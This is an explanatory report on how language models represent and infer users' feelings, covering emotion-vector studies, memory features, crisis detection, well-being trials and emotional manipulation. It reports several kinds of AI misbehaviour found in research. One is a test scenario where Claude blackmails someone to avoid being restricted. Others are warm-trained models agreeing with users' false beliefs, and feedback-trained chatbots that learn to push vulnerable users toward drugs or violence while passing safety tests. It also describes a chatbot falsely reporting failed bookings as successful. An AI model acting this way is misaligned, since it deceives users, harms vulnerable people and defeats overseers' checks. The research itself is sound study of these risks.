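In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a small LLaMA model neutral descriptions of events, with no instruction to be emotional, and added a direction for one of six emotions to its activations. The replies expressed the intended emotion 91% of the time. This shows that the emotion a model expresses can be controlled, but it doesn't show what the model has inferred about the user.

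### The 171 emotion vectors in Claude

The most detailed study of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Anthropic and studied the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among the strongest models when they began.

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote short stories in which a character felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers recorded Claude's activations as it processed each story, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in unemotional text. This produced 171 directions, which they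 call emotion vectors.

These vectors respond to more than emotion words. The one for "sad" became active when a user wrote that a dog had died, and the one for "afraid" when someone reported a break-in. In another test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol for pain. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers.

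That test also shows why the vectors are not a reliable measure of the user's mood. The user with the dangerous dose says they feel great, and may well be right, but the vector reflects how alarming the situation is. A company that used it to track users' moods might record a cheerful person as terrified.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors differ most along a range from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and next most along one from calm, reflective states to angry or playful ones. This arrangement roughly matches Russell's circle. For 45 emotions that people had rated in earlier research, the vectors' positions correlated with the ratings of valence at r = 0.81 and of arousal at r = 0.66.

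The researchers note that the match is not very surprising. Claude learned from human writing, where "joyful" and "cheerful" appear in similar contexts, and they expected much simpler language software to find a similar arrangement. The result shows that Claude has learned how people think about emotions in general, but it is not evidence of whether Claude is right about a particular user's feelings.

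Steering experiments showed that the vectors affect Claude's behaviour. In one, Claude chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers scored its preferences on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude processed an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In a test scenario where Claude could blackmail someone to avoid being restricted, adding "desperate" made blackmail more common and adding "calm" made it rarer. The researchers stress that none of this implies that Claude feels anything.

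### Whose emotion is it?

In a conversation, an emotion vector might be active because of the user's feelings or because of the tone of the coming reply. To separate these causes, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the expected tone of the reply. In one, the user cheerfully announces a plan to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. They compared the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message with their activity at the marker just before the reply.

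The correlation between activity at the end of the user's message and activity just before the reply was only 0.11. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional tone well (r = 0.87), and activity at the end of the user's message predicted it less well (r = 0.59). In all eight cases, the "loving" vector became more active before the reply, whatever the user had expressed. The researchers chose messages for which the user's emotion and the reply's would differ, so the correlation would presumably be higher in everyday conversations, where a happy message often gets a happy reply. Still, where the activity is measured matters a great deal, because a reading taken just before the reply mostly reflects Claude's own tone.

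The researchers then generated dialogues in which they set the emotions of the human and the AI independently, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They looked for four sets of directions, representing each party's emotion during the human's turn and during the assistant's turn. They found only two distinct sets, one for the emotion of whoever is speaking and one for the emotion of the other party. These two sets are nearly unrelated, but each works the same way for human and assistant. They got the same result when they replaced the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

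Claude represents the user's emotion while it replies, but as far as this study could tell, it does so with the same machinery it uses for any two characters in a story. The directions for the other party's emotion also seem to include something of how the current speaker might react to it, so they don't represent the user's emotion alone.

### The search for a lasting record

All of these representations are short-lived. They reflect the emotion that matters for the next few words, so they can stop reflecting a user's grief while Claude explains a tax form. Sofroniew and colleagues wondered whether Claude also constantly tracks how a speaker feels, even when the feeling isn't relevant.

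Researchers wrote dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions and either showed it, hid it or talked about a neutral topic. They then trained a probe to identify the emotion from the character's turns. On new dialogues of the same types, the probe was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% when the character talked about a neutral topic, compared with under 7% for guessing.

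The researchers then ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents. It responded weakly, and the passages where it responded most had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. Someone who saw only the first scores would have concluded that Claude keeps a running record of hidden feelings.

The probe's failure doesn't prove that no such record exists, since it could have missed a more complicated pattern. Claude may also not need one. At every new token, a language model can draw on its stored processing of everything earlier in the conversation, so it can retrieve information about the user's grief when it becomes relevant again. In one experiment consistent with this idea, a text described one calm person and one upset person. When the text later referred to one of them as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became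 active again.

Zhang and Zhong gave Qwen3-4B and a small LLaMA model single messages and trained a probe to recover each message's emotion from the model's internal activity during its reply. The probe still worked hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

But replies to angry people differ in tone from replies to happy ones, so the probe could have detected the soothing tone of the reply rather than a stored fact about the user. The directions in Claude that represent the other party's emotion would also produce this result, even without a constant record of that emotion. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need longer conversations in which the topic changes and the reply doesn't show how the user feels.

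The labels are another weakness of the study. A larger Qwen model labeled the messages by emotion, so the probes learned to reproduce that model's labels. The paper's example of a "sad" message is "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

### What open models add

Outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude because Anthropic does not publish the model's internal numbers. Studies of open models, which anyone can download, support its general findings but suggest that it is hard to infer a person's feelings from a single message.

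In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) measured how easily a classifier could distinguish each pair of emotions using the activations of two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They then mapped the emotions, placing pairs farther apart the easier they were to distinguish. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal significantly in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. It was shaped more like a V than a circle, with "neutral" at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms, which makes sense because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings both tend to be arousing.

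When Choi and Weber asked the same models to pick the emotion of a Reddit comment from the GoEmotions list, Gemma was right about 19% of the time and Mistral about 14%. The map used only comments the models had classified correctly, which presumably made it tidier.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found a similar contrast in three families of open models. They derived emotion directions from artificial sentences and compared them with directions from human-written texts, including tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. On average, the directions for an emotion were very similar across these texts, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 means identical. But as with facial expressions, the average was a poor guide to individual cases, and probes identified the emotion of individual texts correctly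 only 39% to 47% of the time.

Reichman and colleagues also built a steering module that changes which emotion a model registers in a sentence while mostly preserving the sentence's meaning. It worked best for basic emotions such as anger and fear. In principle, a developer could use something similar to make an assistant more or less sensitive to a user's distress, and the user would see no sign of it in the conversation.

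Probes can find more than emotions. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on a LLaMA 2 chatbot to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the conversation. They showed the estimates on a dashboard beside the chat and let users change them, which steered the chatbot's answers. This comes close to the symmetry that Picard proposed in 1995. It is also easier to do for education than for emotion, because a user's education does not change between messages. The system can therefore collect evidence about it throughout the conversation, and the user can check the result.

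### A message, a conversation and a profile

An assistant may infer a user's feelings from a single message, a whole conversation or notes kept between conversations. The evidence is very different for each.

Most of the research described so far concerns single messages or short texts. A wrong inference from one of these may have little consequence, because the next message may correct it. Users can also partly prevent such inferences by not mentioning how they feel.

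Lubrano and colleagues found that models gained little from the extra text as a conversation went on. The models' partial-credit scores for emotion peaked slightly in the middle third of a conversation and were otherwise stable. Their accuracy at judging what the chatbot had done in its replies fell from 87% in the first third to 83% in the last. Longer conversations may be difficult partly because moods change, so an early clue can mislead later on.

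A long conversation could help a model infer more stable characteristics, such as personality. Li and colleagues' survey describes a study in which GPT-4 interviewed people with open-ended questions and estimated their personalities. Its estimates correlated with standard questionnaires at up to 0.44. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people, which may be useful in research but is a weak basis for treating an individual differently. Companies can also analyse finished conversations in bulk. Researchers have run automatic classifiers over large numbers of ChatGPT conversations to find signs of emotional engagement.

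Profiles kept between conversations are a product feature and don't require any representation inside the model. The product stores text about the user and inserts some of it into later conversations, where the model processes it like any other text. The lack of a lasting emotional record in Claude's activations therefore doesn't limit what a product can store.

OpenAI introduced this kind of memory for ChatGPT in February 2024 and said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. In April 2025 it extended the feature so that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as saved memories. Users could view and delete individual saved memories, but the list did not show everything ChatGPT might use from past conversations. Anthropic added memory to Claude later in 2025, with a summary that users could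 read and edit.

The companies presented these memories mainly as a way to keep track of facts, preferences and projects, but a model can also infer feelings from them, even from notes that don't name one. If a user writes "can't sleep again", a note saying "is going through a divorce" or "has an exam on Friday" will affect how the model interprets the message. The user may have mentioned either fact only in passing.

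Some research tools are openly designed to keep emotional records. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of tools that use language models to help people track or reflect on their moods, such as diaries that reply. More than half of the studies appeared in 2025. Most of the tools rely on text, and those that use sensors usually turn the readings into words before the model processes them, which can lose information or carry errors forward. Most of the people who tested the tools were young and connected to a university, so it is unclear how well the tools would work for older people or those outside universities.

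In two studies, background information about people did little to improve how well models inferred their feelings. Lubrano and colleagues repeated their test after giving the models each participant's mood before the conversation and their scores on questionnaires about personality, anxiety, depression and sleep. For most models, overall performance did not improve. When Li and colleagues gave models the age, gender and race of the people who wrote the social media posts, the improvement was statistically significant but marginal. Such information can also introduce stereotypes about gender and culture.

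A product's memory might do better by recording how a particular person expresses themselves, which neither experiment tried. A model that had seen a user write "fine." before three arguments might reasonably become more cautious the fourth time. Like Picard's computer that learns its owner's moods, such a model needs labels, because someone has to tell it whether "fine." meant trouble. Without that correction, one wrong guess saved as "gets irritable when stressed" could affect every later conversation until the user finds and deletes it.

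## Do assistants that respond to feelings help the people who use them?

An assistant can respond to an inferred feeling in a small way, such as softening its tone, or a drastic one, such as alerting a relative. Changing tone needs no special feature, because after a message about a dead dog, a language model is already more likely to produce a gentle reply than a joke. Companies have to deliberately build other responses, such as alerting a relative.

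### What assistants do with an inferred feeling

Google offers developers of voice assistants a setting called Affective Dialog. When it is on, the model tries to interpret the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions and respond accordingly, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*. Developers who move from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1 have to remove the setting because the newer voice model doesn't support it, according to LiveKit's *Gemini Live API*.

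Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI began switching some ChatGPT conversations to a slower reasoning model when it detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI says that this model follows safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and retrained the default model to guide distressed users towards professional help.

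Two more features followed in May 2026. Safety summaries are short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. For example, a question about the height of a bridge may look harmless on its own, but not if the user talked about suicide the night before. OpenAI says in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

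OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the other feature, which lets an adult nominate someone whom ChatGPT may alert in a crisis. As IT Brief New Zealand describes the process, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A trained team then reviews the case, ideally within an hour. Any alert says that self-harm came up and asks the contact to check in, but includes nothing else from the chat. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, warns that the feature is not an emergency service.

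OpenAI's own tests mostly measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies. In October 2025 an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%, and in 97% of those about emotional reliance, up from 50%. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. For safety summaries, OpenAI reports a 39% improvement in safe responses when signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several conversations, but it gives no starting rate, so it is hard to judge how many unsafe responses remain. Replies that satisfy clinicians may still not help users, so finding out whether users are better off requires studying them directly.

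### Three million conversations

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) looked on a large scale for affective use, which means using a chatbot in an emotionally engaged way, such as to seek comfort or company. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the study together, so the company was partly investigating its own product.

The researchers built 25 classifiers, each a simple question about a conversation that a language model answers. Five are broad and cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, dependence and problematic use. The other 20 check for narrower things, such as the user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name, and run only if a related broad classifier gives a positive result. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations have little emotional content. The system made about 36 million classifications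 of more than 3 million conversations, and nobody read the conversations.

The study focused on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. It compared a random sample of them with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Even among about 6,000 English-speaking power users, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. Over about three months, most people's rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose.

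The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey on the ChatGPT website. Power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in each group did. Among the about 400 people with both survey answers and classifier results, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real. They are still crude, because the researchers had checked them against only a small set of examples and ran them on transcripts, which don't capture tone of voice.

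Usage records also can't show how ChatGPT affects people. Someone's conversations may become more emotional over two months because they are growing attached to the chatbot, or because they are going through a divorce.

### The 28-day trial

The same team ran a randomised trial to separate such explanations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. Participants received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging and more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned what people talked about. One group got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, another got impersonal prompts, and the third could discuss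 anything. This made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

The researchers measured four outcomes by questionnaire. The table gives the main regression coefficients, adjusted for each person's starting score, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. A dash means the researchers reported no significant difference.

| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open topic | More daily time (not randomised) |
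|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | – | – | – | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The effects of voice and topic are small. If the coefficients are read as points on each scale, the neutral voice reduced loneliness by 0.04, when participants' scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77. That is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The largest effect, on dependence, is about a seventh. (The size of the coefficients in the last column depends on the unit of time, so they can't be compared directly with the others.)

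Even in the comparison between voice and text, adjusting for time spent undoes some of the randomisation, because the format affected how long people talked. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. Six minutes a day is therefore typical for the engaging voice but unusually keen for text, so the adjusted analysis partly compares different kinds of people. The advantages of voice also faded with heavier use. Among people who talked for longer, those with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those with text.

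Participants finished the month slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable than they began, but nobody was assigned to go without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. If people who felt worse were more likely to drop out, the results are too favourable.

The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but a breakup in the second week might make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. A time limit might therefore protect heavy users or just take away some of a lonely person's company. The heaviest user in the trial averaged 28 minutes a day, so the trial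 provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion app.

The two studies also show that usage data can mislead. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most classifiers triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where the researchers assigned the format at random, text conversations were the more emotional ones. On the ordinary platform, people who want company may prefer to talk aloud, while people who want help with a spreadsheet may prefer to type. Random assignment removed that difference between voice and text users.

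### Comfort from a single exchange

Experiments on shorter exchanges are more encouraging. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) reports five studies with 1,233 participants. Researchers from Manchester and Durham compared supportive messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages that human participants had written for everyday scenarios, such as being passed over for a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. For anger and fear, participants found the chatbots' messages more supportive, and those messages did more to help them feel calm or happy. For sadness, the chatbots' messages and the human ones worked equally well.

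To find the reason, the researchers added or removed validation, such as "I totally understand why you feel sad", but this made no difference to how helpful a message was. Practical suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a specific way to think differently about the problem, made messages more helpful whether a person or a chatbot had written them. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently an earlier version of the same research, tested validation with 196 people and practical advice with 188. Both samples are modest, but the finding is useful because people can copy what the chatbots did.

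Chatbots are also good at reappraisal, which means finding a less distressing way to see a situation. *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, a project with 3,740 participants, found that GPT-4 did this better than trained people. But chatbots have the fewest disadvantages when helping a stranger with a described scenario. A friend would know the person's history, such as two earlier missed promotions, and could visit them.

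Not everyone who shares a feeling wants advice. Chi (2026) and four co-authors examined 178,800 Reddit posts and showed that people who are venting write differently from people who are asking what to do. They scored replies independently for how much they calm distress and how much they escalate it, so the same reply can do both, as "You're right to be furious, now take a deep breath" might.

The best evidence for people with a diagnosable problem is a trial by Heinz and colleagues, which Xi (2026) summarises in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*. Participants had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and those who used a generative AI chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of the difference may come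 from hope and attention rather than from what the chatbot wrote.

*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which more Americans thought chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than thought they help. Users tend to be more positive about chatbots. In a US survey cited in the Manchester report, 93% of young adults who had used ChatGPT to manage their emotions found its advice helpful. Neither survey measures how chatbots affect the people who use them, because most of the public has not used them this way and people who find something unhelpful tend to stop using it.

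### Warmer models make more mistakes

A reply can make someone feel better and still be wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer style makes errors more likely. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, all with checkable answers.

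The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects the mistake, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees.

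Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth was the cause. A developer who ran only standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would probably miss the problem, because the warm models did about as well on them as before, except for the smallest, which lost some general knowledge.

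The result depends partly on how warmth is defined. Ibrahim and colleagues included validating language in their definition, and a model trained to validate feelings may easily learn to validate claims too. A developer could instead reward warmth and accuracy together, which this experiment did not test. The experiment still shows that warmth can reduce accuracy if developers don't guard against it. The loss is greatest with sad users, who need to be contradicted if, for example, they believe that doubling their tablets will help.

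If validation adds little to how helpful a message is, as the Manchester experiments suggest, developers could avoid some of this risk by having assistants validate much less and offer practical suggestions instead.

### Finding the few people in crisis

Crisis features have to detect a very small share of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap among the three groups.

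Suppose a detector flags 90% of the people in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, 1,500 are in crisis. The detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. Then

P(crisis | alert) = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 0.12

and only about 12% of the alerts are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be nearly 99.9%.

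OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares its task to testing for a rare disease, but it does not give its detector's sensitivity or specificity. The 0.15% is uncertain for the same reason, since a detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1% even if nobody were in crisis. OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates that may change materially. They also leave out anyone in crisis who never mentions it to ChatGPT.

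Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens next. Let F be the harm of acting when there is no crisis, M the harm of failing to act when there is one, and p the probability that an alert is correct. Acting is better on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a crisis is 99 times as bad as showing a helpline number unnecessarily, ChatGPT should show the number whenever a crisis is at least 1% likely. Alerting a relative by mistake is more harmful. If it is a quarter as bad as missing a crisis, a crisis must be at least 20% likely to justify the alert, so a 12% chance is not enough. Both thresholds assume that acting helps, which is less certain for a helpline number than for a visit from a friend.

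A second check can raise the probability that an alert is correct, which is presumably why OpenAI has people review cases before it alerts a trusted contact. Suppose the reviewers approve 90% of real cases and 5% of false alarms. That leaves 1,215 real cases and about 500 false ones, so 71% of alerts are correct. But the number of people in crisis whose contacts aren't alerted rises from 150 to 285, and reviewers have to look at the private conversations of thousands of people who were never in danger.

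False alarms can do harm even when the response is mild. A widow who gets a helpline number each time she mentions her husband's death may stop mentioning it. Missing a real crisis, however, can be fatal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* admits that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity. Lowering the classifier's threshold would catch more such cases but also produce more false alarms. OpenAI is not entirely free to choose this balance, because some US states now regulate how companion chatbots respond to suicidal users.

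Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now alert your 'Trusted Contact' in critical moments* (2026) reports that OpenAI already faced lawsuits over self-harm when it launched the feature. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Even if the courts accept the allegations, individual cases cannot show how often ChatGPT harms or helps people.

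### Is simulated empathy a deception?

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, thinks that better detectors and better replies would not solve the problem. Her book *Artificial Intimacy* came out on 29 September 2026 (Cole, 2026, *How AI Chatbots Are 'Deskilling' Human Empathy*). In an October interview (Laine Perfas, 2026, *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*), she called the use of the first person "the original sin of chatbots". The words "I understand" from a chatbot imply that someone is there who understands. She argues that people are built to respond to that, but once the conversation is over, "There is nobody there who cares about you."

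The usual reply is that users know they are talking to a machine and benefit anyway, and there is some evidence for this. *Emotional Support through AI* (Hu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 279 people vented to an AI. Some knew it was an AI, and the others thought it was a person. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups. The experiment had no group that vented to nobody, so some of the relief may have come from putting the problem into words. In the Manchester studies, many participants correctly guessed that a chatbot had written their message, and it seems to have helped them no less.

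People can take comfort from something they know to be a machine, but they appear to feel closer when they think they are talking to a person. The Debrief's *AI Outperformed Humans at Emotional Connections* describes two randomised trials with 492 participants, in which AI-written replies could create more closeness than human ones, but worked best when people believed that a person had written them. This partly answers Turkle, because it suggests that users do take into account what they are talking to. It also gives companies that sell closeness a reason to keep users from remembering that they are talking to a machine.

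Knowing that a machine has no feelings does not fully protect people, though. The computer science students in Nass and Reeves's experiments knew that the computer had no feelings and were still polite to it. In the 28-day trial, participants who thought the chatbot shared their emotions tended to become more dependent on it, while those who thought it could recognise and express concern about their feelings tended to socialise more with other people. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, but they fit Turkle's view that it matters whether people think somebody is there.

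Developers could also act on Turkle's complaint about the first person. Picard's sympathetic program never called itself "I", and frustrated players still returned to their game for longer. By contrast, in OpenAI's own example of a good reply to someone who prefers AI to people, ChatGPT begins by saying that it is "really glad you enjoy talking with me", then encourages the user to value human company. The advice is sensible, but it would work without the claim to be glad, which is the kind of claim Turkle objects to.

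Turkle also argues that chatbots will change what people expect of each other, even if nobody is deceived. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. A chatbot is always available, never tired and never needs comforting in return, so a busy friend may start to seem inadequate. The link between heavy use and less socialising is consistent with this, but the month-long trial was too short to test the claim and did not measure what participants expected of their friends. Sarah Walker, one of the Durham researchers, makes a related point about practical advice, noting that a chatbot can suggest a walk but cannot come along as a friend could.

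Finally, Turkle argues that governments cut funding for therapy and social work, and technology companies then offer chatbots as the only affordable solution. In the trial by Heinz and colleagues, the chatbot did better than a waiting list, which is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise wait months for treatment. But a government deciding whether to fund more therapists needs to know how the chatbot compares with a therapist, which the trial did not test.

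## Can knowledge of a user's feelings be used to manipulate them?

A company that can tell when a user is lonely can use that knowledge to comfort them, or to keep them talking longer than they wanted. Picard saw the second possibility early, when a program she had designed to express sympathy kept frustrated players playing a dull game. Whether such influence counts as manipulation depends on how it works, and philosophers disagree about which kinds qualify.

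### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons that people can examine, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason.

The distinction is harder to apply to a real message. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested a reply drawn from companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends, partners or confidants. When the user says she is leaving, the chatbot answers, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

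One account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without thinking about it. By that standard the plea is not manipulation, because the user reads it, knows what she is being asked to do and can decide for herself. On a weaker version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) attributes to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, manipulation is hidden influence. Something may be hidden here, since the user sees a companion asking her to stay and not a company that earns more if she does. But people usually notice when someone is trying to make them feel guilty, and they still call it manipulation. If the account is broadened to include every non-rational influence, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulative.

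The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed another account in 1978, that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This fits the plea much better. "I exist solely for you" is false of a commercial chatbot, and "I need you" plays on the user's reluctance to hurt anyone and, if she is lonely, on her loneliness. Rudinow's account also explains why inferred feelings matter, because a weakness is easier to exploit if you know about it. But it is hard to decide what counts as a weakness, since reluctance to abandon someone in need is normally a virtue. One could answer that the plea exploits her kindness because the need is invented, but then the plea is manipulative mainly because it deceives her.

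Using a person's feelings is not always wrong under either account. Suppose the same app writes, "It's one in the morning, and you told me late nights make you anxious." The message also uses what the app knows about her feelings to change what she does, but it gives her a true reason she can weigh. Emotional manipulation is influence through feelings that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.

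Manipulation can be wrong even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. Pleading with a user to stay treats her judgement as an obstacle, even if she ignores the plea. If she stays and misses her last train, that is a further harm.

### Why targeting pays

Suppose that a plea to stay adds 6 minutes to a conversation with a lonely user, but annoys everyone else and costs 2 minutes with each of them. If 20% of users are lonely, sending the plea to everyone changes the average conversation by

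0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4 minutes

and a company that tested it would drop it. If the company could send the plea only to lonely users, it would gain 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 minutes per user. The message is the same in both cases, and only the knowledge of who is lonely makes it profitable.

No system can identify loneliness perfectly, but it doesn't need to. If it flags a share s of the lonely users and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the gain per user is

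1.2s − 1.6f

With s = 0.7 and f = 0.2, the gain is 0.52 minutes. Out of every 100 users, 14 lonely ones and 16 others receive the plea, so the company gains time overall even though the system is wrong about most of the people it targets. Sending the plea produces an expected gain whenever the probability p that a user is lonely satisfies 6p > 2(1 − p), or p > 0.25. Since 20% of all users are lonely, a weak clue such as writing after midnight could be enough to raise p above 0.25.

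These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the poor accuracy of emotion recognition gives users little protection. A 30% chance that somebody is lonely is far too low for a diagnosis, but in this example it is high enough to make a plea worthwhile. Users are better protected by the fact that they may leave for good if they get annoyed, though a company that measures only the minutes in one conversation would miss that loss.

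### Manipulation that nobody planned

A chatbot can learn to exploit users' feelings without anyone planning it. If engineers train a chatbot to maximise the length of conversations, training makes a reply more likely when similar replies led to longer conversations. If pleas to stay work on lonely users, and those users' messages contain clues to their loneliness, the chatbot can learn to plead when the clues are present, even if the engineers never thought about loneliness.

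Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this kind of targeting in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small Llama model that already had safety training and used other language models to simulate users, who rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on its best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

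Not all real users would reward such replies, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only 2% of users rewarding them. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

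This kind of harm is hard to detect. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A random sample of 100 of its conversations would include, on average, only two with the users it had learned to exploit.

It was also hard to prevent. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but backfired in one, where the chatbot had to book trips with a tool that failed. Instead of learning to tell users falsely that the booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the chatbot learned to talk them out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

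The experiment included simulated users designed to reward harmful replies, so it shows what training does if such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The exploitable users also differed from the others in lasting traits written into their descriptions, and a passing mood would give the chatbot fewer clues. Larger models from another family behaved similarly, so the result is not limited to one small model.

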